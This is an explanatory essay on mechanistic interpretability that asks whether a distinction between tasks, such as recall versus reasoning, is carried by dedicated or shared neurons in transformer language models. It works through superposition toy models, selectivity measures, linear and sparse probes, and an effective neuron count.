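# Dedicated and shared neurons: how language models carry the distinction between two tasks

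## What would it mean for a distinction to have its own neurons?

A language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces (tokens) and predicts the next one. The same network can answer a trivia question, add two numbers and write a line of code. Since its outputs differ from task to task, its internal activity must differ too. The difference may be confined to a few neurons that do little else, or spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes.

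Whether a distinction has its own neurons matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. If a handful of neurons did nothing except mark the difference between recalling a fact and reasoning to an answer, researchers could monitor them easily, and switching them off would affect only that distinction. If the difference is spread over neurons that have other uses, switching them off damages those uses too.

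"What is the capital of France?" calls for a fact that the model learned in training. "On which continent is the country whose capital is Paris?" calls for two steps of reasoning, from Paris to France and from France to Europe. A distinction like this, between two conditions under which a model processes text, is a *contrast*. Researchers study this contrast between recall and reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), for instance, reports partly separate circuits for the two. However, a model may have seen "Paris" and "Europe" together so often that it answers the continent question from memory, so the wording of a question doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or reasoned to it.

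### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds its own result. At any layer, the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

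Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the stream of one token and writes to the stream of another. In the capital question, some head has to bring information about "France" to the end of the sentence, where the model must produce "Paris". The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix W, applies a nonlinear function φ to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by another matrix V to get something it can add back to the stream:

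h = φ(Wx), and then m = Vh

Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a gated version in which h is the entry-by-entry product of φ(Gx) and Wx, where G is another matrix. In both versions, V is called the *down-projection* because h is longer than x, typically about four times as long.

A *neuron* is one entry of h, the hidden layer inside the MLP block, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in these units. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Attention heads and entries of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense.

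### Why these coordinates and not others

Suppose we rotate the residual stream, so that every vector x becomes Rx, and adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream to match. Apart from a small complication in the normalisation steps, the model computes the same function as before, but each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old ones. The architecture therefore doesn't give any individual coordinate a meaning.

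Inside the MLP block, rotating the activations before φ and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because φ acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU, the simplest common choice of φ, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can therefore reorder a layer's neurons without changing the computation, but we can't mix them this way.

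A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinates that the architecture treats specially in this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for the coordinates of such a basis. The paper adds that a privileged basis may make *features*, the properties of the input that a model represents, more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

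The exact point of measurement matters. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit-tracing work used the block's output m when it compared neurons with other units. But m is already in the coordinates of the residual stream, so we learn little about neurons from finding its entries hard to interpret.

In practice, a few of the stream's coordinates are privileged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. By the rotation argument, large values should have been spread over all the coordinates. The researchers then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream. The researchers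 tentatively attribute the special coordinates to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. If they are right, the special coordinates are a by-product of training that the model does not need.

### How many neurons, and what else they do

The statement that a contrast has "its own neurons" combines two claims, one about how many neurons carry the contrast and one about what else those neurons do. Either claim can be true without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

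The tables below show invented activations for four neurons, which represent a whole layer. They cover the two questions and two texts to which the contrast does not apply, a piece of Python code and a recipe. In each table, the absolute differences between the capital and continent columns add up to 4.

Here a single neuron carries the contrast and does nothing else:

| Neuron | Capital question | Continent question | Python code | Recipe |
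|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron A is *dedicated*. In the next case a single neuron still carries the contrast, but it has other uses:

| Neuron | Capital question | Continent question | Python code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

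Neuron A still separates the two questions as well as before, but it is now *shared* and *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Seeing that A is active is no longer enough to conclude that the model is inferring anything.

A contrast can also have many neurons, all of them dedicated:

| Neuron | Capital question | Continent question | Python code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
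| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Or it can have many, all of them shared:

| Neuron | Capital question | Continent question | Python code | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

No neuron in this last table looks like a neuron for inference. But adding A and B and subtracting C and D gives −2 on the capital question, 2 on the continent question, −1 on the code and 0 on the recipe. A weighted combination of neurons is called a *direction*, and this one marks the contrast far more cleanly than any of its members. Shared neurons also don't show that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic while the directions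 of the features stay at right angles to one another.

Without the last two columns, the table with one dedicated neuron and the table with one shared neuron are identical. A study that compares only two sets of prompts lacks the data in those columns, so it cannot distinguish dedicated neurons from shared ones, however many neurons it examines. To count the neurons that carry a contrast, a researcher needs only the two kinds of question but has to look at every neuron. Showing that one neuron is dedicated requires a very wide range of text, though the researcher can ignore the other neurons.

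One neuron can be enough to tell the questions apart without being the only one that can. In the table with four dedicated neurons, neuron A is enough by itself, but three others carry the same information. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, counts a network's behaviour as near-discrete when a small part of the network is causally involved in processing a single piece of linguistic information, even if other parts are involved too.

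### Three things a study may be looking for

Papers that report "reasoning neurons" or "task neurons" may use these terms for quite different things. Some look for neurons that signal which condition applies. Such a neuron would be active whenever a question requires inference, whatever the country or phrasing, and inactive whenever a stored fact is enough. It need not help produce the word "Europe".

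A neuron can help compute the answer to a task without distinguishing that task from another. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fifty questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron in layer 23 that they group under the label "say a capital". By scaling its activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on a majority of the questions. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron on this two-step task. But a neuron that helps the model name a capital could also help it answer a plain recall question, in which case the neuron's activity would not distinguish recall from reasoning. Steering on questions about capitals also doesn't show what the neuron does in other text.

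A neuron's activity can also differ between two sets of prompts for reasons other than the task. The two example questions differ in length, in whether they name France or Paris, and in their answers, and only one contains the word "continent". A neuron that responds to that word separates the two questions perfectly but has nothing to do with inference. A researcher can detect this with the control question "On which continent is France?", which contains the word but asks for a stored fact. With 458,752 neurons to choose from, a researcher should expect to find some that react to almost any difference in wording.

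A neuron that signals the condition must differ in activity between the two conditions, but a neuron that helps compute the answer need not differ if both tasks use it. A neuron whose activity differs may also do neither of these things. The survey by Shi and colleagues grades evidence about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Reading a property off the activations supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while a claim near the top requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. A list of neurons that differ between two prompt sets is the easiest of these results to obtain, and it supports the weakest claim.

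### Local and distributed codes

Boleda describes a dispute, running since the middle of the 20th century, between symbolic approaches to language and cognition, which use discrete categories such as "noun", and continuous approaches, which use vectors. In her view, language models do both. One of her examples is a translation system that predates transformers, in which changing a single neuron turned the French "a appuyé" ("supported") into "appuie" ("supports"). Neuroscientists have long asked whether neurons in the brain are dedicated to single things. The possibilities range from the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, to a code in which every cell helps represent nearly everything. Sparse codes, in which only a small fraction of neurons is active at any time, lie between these extremes. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations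 in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, treats sparsity as a link between brains and artificial networks. But a neuron in a sparse code is not necessarily dedicated to one thing, since it can be silent nearly all the time and still respond to unrelated things when it fires.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, works through a set of examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to show the range between local and distributed codes. The examples use sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs eight, and a green square activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns. Olah argues that these codes involve two different strategies and don't simply range from less distributed to more.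 The eight-neuron code represents objects by their meaningful parts, which he calls composition. The four-neuron code represents more unrelated objects than it has neurons, which is superposition. He also warns, in a point that applies directly to contrasts, that a simple classifier can read "red" off the sixteen-neuron code by adding up the neurons for red objects, although that code has no feature for red.

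Neuroscientists also study shared neurons, and say that a cell shows *mixed selectivity* when it responds to several variables at once. It might respond to both the picture an animal has just seen and the task the animal must perform with it. Such a cell provides something separate cells would not if it responds to a particular combination of the variables, but not if it simply adds their influences. For example, let a and b be neurons that are each 0 or 1, and suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of them is on. It cannot do this by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of a and b. If we add a mixed neuron c that is on only when both a and b are on, then a + b − 2c is 1 when the later neuron should fire and 0 otherwise. This kind of sharing helps a network compute, even if the network has neurons to spare.

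## How does superposition make neurons shared, and which distinctions might escape it?

A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, but far more properties of text could help predict the next token. If every property needed its own neuron, the layer could represent only a small share of them. In *superposition*, the network represents more features than the layer has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, so at least some neurons have to serve several features. Some contrasts may still not rely on shared neurons, and those that do may not need many.

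### Features as directions

The usual model of superposition treats a layer's activations h as a sum. Each feature i has a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a fixed direction wᵢ:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A later layer can read feature i back by taking the dot product of wᵢ and h, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. If wᵢ has length 1, this gives

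wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, where the sum runs over all other features j

The sum on the right is *interference*. Every other active feature contributes its strength times the overlap between its direction and wᵢ. Directions at right angles don't overlap, but an m-dimensional space fits only m of them. It fits exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, so a wide layer can hold very many features if a little interference is acceptable.

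To see this in a layer with only two neurons, take three features: the text is Python code, a geography question or a recipe. Their directions all have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another. (The negative values are possible in a gated MLP, where a neuron's activation can have either sign.)

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1 | 0 |
| Geography question | −0.5 | 0.87 |
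| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to two unrelated ones, geography questions and recipes. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so on a geography question the readouts are −0.5 for code, 1 for geography and −0.5 for recipes. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 0, 1 and 0. Shi and colleagues point out that this works whenever only one of the features is active. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as if the text had none of them.

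A geography question and a recipe differ only on neuron 2, by about 1.7, while neuron 1 has the same activation on both. But neuron 2 is not dedicated to this contrast, because it also carries part of the difference between code and each of the other two. If we set neuron 2 to zero on a geography question, h becomes (−0.5, 0), and the readouts after the ReLU are 0.25 for geography and 0.25 for recipes. The model can no longer distinguish the two, and it has also lost three quarters of the geography signal.

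### When features share a dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied when superposition arises by training small networks to compress a list of feature strengths f into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wf, and then f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. In the artificial data each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an *importance* Iᵢ, which stands for how much it would help a real network with its task. Training minimises the reconstruction errors weighted by importance:

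loss = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − fᵢ′)²

With five features and two dimensions, how the network represented the features depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it kept the four most important features in two pairs and dropped the fifth. The two features in each pair shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

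Without the final ReLU, superposition never helps, because representing an extra feature adds at least as much error through interference as it removes. The ReLU makes some interference harmless. When one feature is active, it pushes the readout of a feature represented in the opposite direction below zero, and the ReLU sets that readout back to zero. A negative offset in b can remove small positive interference in the same way, but it also slightly weakens the active features. Errors then arise mainly when several features are active together, which seldom happens if they are sparse.

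A small calculation shows how frequency and importance enter. Suppose one dimension has to serve two independent features, A and B, which are always either 0 or 1. A is active with probability p_A and has importance I_A, and likewise for B. If the network reconstructs a dropped feature as 0, the expected losses are:

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| A gets the dimension, B is dropped | I_B p_B |
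| B gets the dimension, A is dropped | I_A p_A |
| A and B share it, in opposite directions | (I_A + I_B) p_A p_B |

Sharing a dimension fails only when both features are active, because they then cancel. Sharing gives a lower loss than giving the dimension to A alone if p_A is below I_B / (I_A + I_B). For two equally important features this threshold is one half, which agrees with a calculation by Shi and colleagues for identical features. If A is ten times as important as B and at least as frequent, the threshold is 1/11, so A gets the dimension to itself once it is active on more than about 9% of inputs. How often B is active doesn't affect this comparison, because both losses are proportional to p_B.

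Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three outcomes in trained networks. They varied the sparsity of two competing features and the importance of one, from a tenth to ten times that of the other. They found sharp boundaries between the regions where the network dropped that feature, shared its dimension or gave it its own. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to share first as sparsity rose. The most important features kept their own dimensions longest, but they too shared at high sparsity.

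Having "its own dimension" also comes in degrees. One measure, the *capacity* of a feature, divides the squared overlap of its direction with itself by the sum of its squared overlaps with all directions, including itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity equals 1 if no other feature's direction overlaps its own direction, wᵢ. Each of the three features at 120 degrees to one another has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so a feature that gets a larger share leaves less for the others.

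### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, so polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the dot product of the two directions is still zero, so neither feature interferes with the other.

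Before the rotation, the difference between a text with only the first feature and a text with only the second is (1, −1), carried equally by two dedicated neurons. After the rotation, it is (1.41, 0), which lies entirely on neuron 1. The contrast has gone from two neurons to one, even though both neurons have become polysemantic.

A trained network can end up with such mixtures for several reasons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests that training may stop at a solution that performs well but mixes features unnecessarily. Two features that usually occur together may also end up in one neuron as a weighted combination. Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. A network that has to multiply x by y can use the identity

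xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and approximate each square with a few neurons. These neurons respond to x + y or x − y, so they look polysemantic to anyone who tests x and y separately, although the problem has only two dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found another route. In their models every feature could have had its own neuron, but random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training then preserved the arrangement.

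How much each source contributes to polysemanticity in language models is unknown, and Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured it in a trained model. The essay gives no demonstrated case of polysemanticity in a real model where superposition plays no part, and its author thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction.

Both ideas differ from the mixed selectivity of brain cells. In the neuroscience models that Shi and colleagues compare with superposition, every variable has a value on every trial; for example, the animal is always performing one task or the other. Superposition, by contrast, works because most features are absent most of the time. Nonlinear mixed selectivity is also supposed to help by spreading activity over more dimensions, whereas superposition is supposed to help by fitting many features into few dimensions.

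### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network only has to store features and read them back. An MLP block also computes new features from old ones, and it can do this with shared neurons too. A small hand-built network shows how. It receives a first name and a last name and has to decide whether they belong to the same famous athlete, out of eight such as Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. One neuron per athlete would solve the task, but this network needs only six. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on the first and last names of four athletes, and computes

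ReLU(number of its names in the input − 1)

Each neuron is active only when it recognises both the first name and the last name. Each athlete activates exactly three neurons, and no two athletes activate the same three. The network adds up the activations, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive.

"Peyton Manning" activates three neurons and passes. "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that Manning and Ruth share, and fails. "Babe Jordan" activates none. No neuron is dedicated to a single athlete, and some respond to wrong pairs, but their combined activations always give the right answer. The gap between the number of athletes and the number of neurons needed widens as names are added, and 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

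A six-neuron network that researchers trained on the same task used this method only in part. A couple of its neurons gave evidence for known names, as just described. Others worked in pairs that gave evidence against wrong combinations. For example, a pair could use scores of 1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, 2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning, and 3 for Michael and −3 for Jordan. The two neurons would compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores in the input. For a known name, s is zero and both neurons output zero. For "Peyton Ruth", s is 1, so the first neuron is active.

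Two neurons of this kind can recognise any number of names, provided that no first or last name belongs to two athletes. They only mark whether a name is known, and discard the athlete's identity, which a model would need to recall the athlete's sport. In the hand-built network, six shared neurons carry the same distinction and preserve the identity. A model may therefore use a few dedicated neurons for a distinction it needs only as a yes or no, even when the details behind it are in superposition. Researchers found the two-neuron solution harder to reach, and obtained it reliably only with favourable starting weights or extra help during training.

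Other small networks learn to share neurons when the inputs are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each feature. Without sharing, each feature x needs two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), but the trained network used fewer neurons than it had features. The nonlinearity gives these neurons a privileged basis, so a privileged basis doesn't prevent sharing.

The training objective can determine whether neurons are shared. In experiments that Shi and colleagues describe, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(f) for each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed the function for half of the features and dropped the rest. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all the features about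 equally well. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped to compute ten to twelve features. An earlier experiment appeared to produce this kind of sharing with squared error, but the advantage of sharing disappeared once researchers removed a linear mixture of the features from the target. Language models are trained to minimise a different loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, so these experiments don't settle which kind of solution to expect in them.

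Computing new features also takes more neurons than storing them. A layer of m neurons can store exponentially many sparse features, as long as only a few are active at once. But Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and precision can compute at most on the order of m² / log m outputs if it must be able to handle every task in the family. A feature can also be readable even if the network doesn't use it. According to Shi and colleagues, even suitable random networks make the feature "A and B" readable for every pair of inputs.

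### Would a processing condition escape?

These results suggest that contrasts such as recall versus reasoning might escape superposition, while names and other rare details continue to share dimensions. A condition that lasts for a whole passage is active alongside many other features in succession. If its direction overlapped with theirs, it and those features would interfere with each other at every token. If the condition also matters a great deal for predicting the text, training should favor keeping its direction clear, even if that means losing several rarer features.

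Another toy model makes the role of frequency more precise. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose analysis Shi and colleagues summarise, found that the best allocation depends on a feature's *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean divided by the square of its variance. Features that are rarely active have a high kurtosis. Above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is on with probability p and otherwise off, the kurtosis is

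1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

This value is about 98 at p = 1%, far into the range where sharing can help, and 1 at p = 50%. It falls below 3 once p exceeds about 21%, so a condition that holds for a quarter or half of all text would be on the all-or-nothing side, where the model might not represent it at all. However, this extrapolates the threshold to one frequent feature among thousands of rare ones.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, tested the effect of frequency at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features in the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues introduced. As they made the network wider, it represented the most frequent features first. Their analysis also shows that more frequent features occupy more dimensions and receive less interference. This supports the direction of the prediction, but not the claim that frequent features escape superposition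 altogether. When all features were equally frequent, the network represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tried. They examined the effect of unequal frequencies on individual features in a network with 1,000 dimensions, or a tenth of a dimension per feature on average, so a feature could have several times the average share and still overlap with many others. The most frequent feature in that experiment was active on about 0.5% of inputs, only about six times as often as the rarest, so the experiment covered nothing close to the frequency of a condition that holds for half of all text.

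The evidence from a full-sized language model is more indirect. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many). They report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. This fits the idea that the model gives priority to frequent concepts, but the dictionary's training also favors frequent concepts, so the pattern may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

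The prediction also depends on assumptions that a real contrast between tasks may not meet. The toy models treat each input separately, so a condition that lasts for a whole passage has no advantage unless it is also frequent across all the text. Questions that require reasoning may make up only a small part of a model's training data. Importance means usefulness for predicting the next token, which may not match what interests researchers. A model that already represents the wording and subject of a question may gain little from a separate signal for "this requires inference". The calculations also assume that features are independent, but a processing condition occurs together with many other features, such as question words and characteristic phrases, and the model could represent them jointly.

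Even if all these assumptions hold, the prediction concerns dimensions and not neurons. In the compression experiments, h has no nonlinearity of its own, so rotating all the feature directions together changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. These experiments can't show that a feature with its own dimension will line up with a neuron. Consider a layer of four neurons with these features:

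| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing condition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Feature D | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four directions are at right angles to one another, so the condition has its own dimension and the other features don't interfere with it. But it uses every neuron in the layer, and each neuron also helps represent two other features.

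In a real MLP block, the nonlinearity gives training some incentive to align features with neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that this incentive is weak for sparse features, because a mixed neuron causes errors mainly when several of its features are active at once, which is rare. By the same reasoning, the incentive should be stronger for a condition that co-occurs with almost every other feature. This makes context neurons, which respond to the language or subject of a whole passage, more plausible than neurons dedicated to a single rare fact, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular condition will have its own neuron.

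## What can activations alone show?

The simplest way to look for the neurons that carry a contrast is to run the model on prompts from both conditions, record the activations and compare them. This requires no change to the model, and a researcher can examine every neuron at once. The comparison shows how well neurons predict the condition, alone or in groups. But one strong neuron can predict it as well as hundreds of weak ones combined, so accurate prediction doesn't show how many neurons carry the contrast.

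### How selective is one neuron?

*Selectivity* is how much a neuron's activity differs between the two conditions. One measure is the difference in firing probability:

Δp = P(fires | reasoning) − P(fires | recall)

If a neuron fires on 90% of reasoning prompts and 10% of recall prompts, Δp is 0.8. With equal numbers of each prompt type, guessing "reasoning" whenever the neuron fires is right 90% of the time. Calculating Δp requires a threshold for firing. Zero is the obvious choice for a ReLU, but neurons in a gated MLP are almost never exactly zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) instead treats roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer as on and the rest as off.

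Another measure, *Cohen's d*, uses the strength of the activations as well:

d = (mean on reasoning prompts − mean on recall prompts) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within each condition, averaged over the two conditions. If the activations in both conditions follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold correctly classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of the prompts, where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d of 0.2 gives 54%, a d of 1 gives 69% and a d of 4 gives 97.7%.

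The two measures can disagree. A neuron that fires on every prompt, but more strongly on reasoning prompts, has a Δp of zero and may have a large d. The reverse can happen in gated MLPs, whose neurons take both positive and negative values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on half of the reasoning prompts, −1 on the other half and near 0 on recall prompts. Its d is close to zero, although it is active only during reasoning. Computing selectivity separately for each sign solves this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one per sign, because its positive and negative activations respond to nearly perpendicular input directions.

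Testing every neuron also produces many false positives. If none of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had anything to do with a contrast, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 23,000 of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they used a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests, they found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. An uncorrected analysis still found components that correlated with whether a film review was positive.

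The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about one in nine million. With 100 prompts per condition, a neuron then needs an observed d of about 0.8 to pass. This excludes nearly all false positives, but also nearly all weak neurons that do carry the contrast. A neuron with a true d of 0.2 would need about 1,400 prompts per condition to pass half the time. A list of significant neurons may therefore be short only because the researcher used few prompts.

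### One strong neuron or 400 weak ones

A *linear probe* is a classifier that gives every neuron in a layer a weight and adds up the weighted activations. If the probe predicts the condition of new prompts well, some direction in the layer carries the contrast.

Suppose k neurons each have the same d, and their random variation within each condition is independent. When we add up their activations, the difference between the conditions grows k-fold, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √k. The pooled separation is therefore

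D = d√k

For 400 neurons with a d of 0.2 each, D is 0.2 × √400 = 4. A probe that reads all 400 is 97.7% accurate, the same as a probe that reads one neuron with a d of 4. A probe that reads only one of the 400 is 54% accurate.

This result is fragile, because neurons in a real layer don't vary independently. If every pair has a correlation of ρ within each condition, the separation becomes

D = d√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

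A correlation of only 0.01 reduces D from 4 to 1.79 and accuracy to about 81%. Adding more neurons of the same kind can't raise accuracy above 84%, because D never exceeds d/√ρ, which is 2 here.

The loss occurs because switching tasks shifts all 400 neurons in the same direction, as the shared noise does. If half of them were more active on reasoning and half on recall, the probe would subtract one group from the other, which would cancel the shared noise and keep accuracy near 97.8%. So we can't infer a probe's accuracy from the individual neurons' d values alone, or those d values from the accuracy.

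### An effective number of neurons

To describe how widely a contrast is spread, we can count each neuron in proportion to its contribution. For independent neurons, the squared separations add up:

D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

So dᵢ² is the contribution of neuron i. The *participation ratio* turns these contributions into an effective count:

PR = (Σ dᵢ²)² / Σ dᵢ⁴

One neuron with a d of 4 contributes 16, so the participation ratio is 16² / 256 = 1. With 400 neurons that each have a d of 0.2, the contributions are 0.04 each and also add up to 16, but the ratio is 256 / 0.64 = 400. The accuracy is the same in both cases.

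In mixed cases, the participation ratio gives the most weight to the strongest neurons. If one neuron has a d of 3 and 175 neurons have a d of 0.2, D is again 4 and the ratio is about 3.1, even though the weak neurons supply 44% of D².

The ratio also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the 400 weak neurons all have the same amount of noise. We can rotate their activations so that the first new coordinate is their sum divided by 20. That coordinate has a d of 4 and the other 399 have a d of zero, so the participation ratio falls from 400 to 1, although the probe's accuracy doesn't change. A low ratio for neurons is therefore informative only in comparison with other coordinates. In a randomly chosen rotation, the ratio is typically about a third of the number of dimensions, or roughly 4,800 for a Llama layer with 14,336 neurons. If the ratio for the actual neurons is far lower, the contrast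 lines up with neurons much better than chance would explain.

The formula ignores correlations. With a correlation of 0.01, the 400 neurons still have a participation ratio of 400, although D² falls from 16 to 3.2. Like any measure based on only two conditions, the formula also can't distinguish dedicated neurons from shared ones.

### Probes that read only k neurons

A *sparse probe* may use at most k neurons. Training such probes for a range of k gives a curve that shows how quickly accuracy rises as the probe reads more neurons. For the examples above, the accuracies are:

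| Neurons read (k) | One neuron with d = 4 | 400 independent neurons with d = 0.2 | The same 400 with correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 25 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| 400 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 81.5% |

The researcher first has to find the best k neurons. A Llama layer contains more than 100 million pairs of neurons, so trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as k grows. The usual shortcut is to rank neurons by the difference between their mean activations in the two conditions and keep the top k.

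*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared this shortcut with more elaborate methods. It scored probes by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with *recall* (the share of true cases that it finds). On average, the single neuron with the largest mean difference scored 0.83, and a method designed to find the provably best set did no better. A randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57. With eight neurons, the shortcut scored 0.89 and a random choice about 0.76. Even random neurons carry a good deal of information, so when scores are plotted against the number of neurons, part of the rise comes from reading more of them, and a curve for random neurons on the same plot shows how much.

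A rising curve can also have causes other than superposition. The researchers give the example of a feature for living female soccer players, which a model might represent with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Probes would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, although each neuron has a single clear meaning. A probe for athletes might also need several neurons because each responds to one sport. A researcher can check this directly, since only one of those neurons should be active for any given athlete.

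A flat curve is ambiguous too, because a sparse probe is designed to find the smallest sufficient set of neurons and leaves out redundant ones. Suppose ten neurons each have a d of 4 and are perfectly correlated. A probe on one of them is 97.7% accurate and adding the other nine doesn't help, so the curve looks the same as it would for a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning, which means removing the selected neurons, retraining the probe and repeating until accuracy drops. The participation ratio, which is 10 here, would also reveal the redundancy.

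### Context neurons in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are open models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer and tested the probes on separate data.

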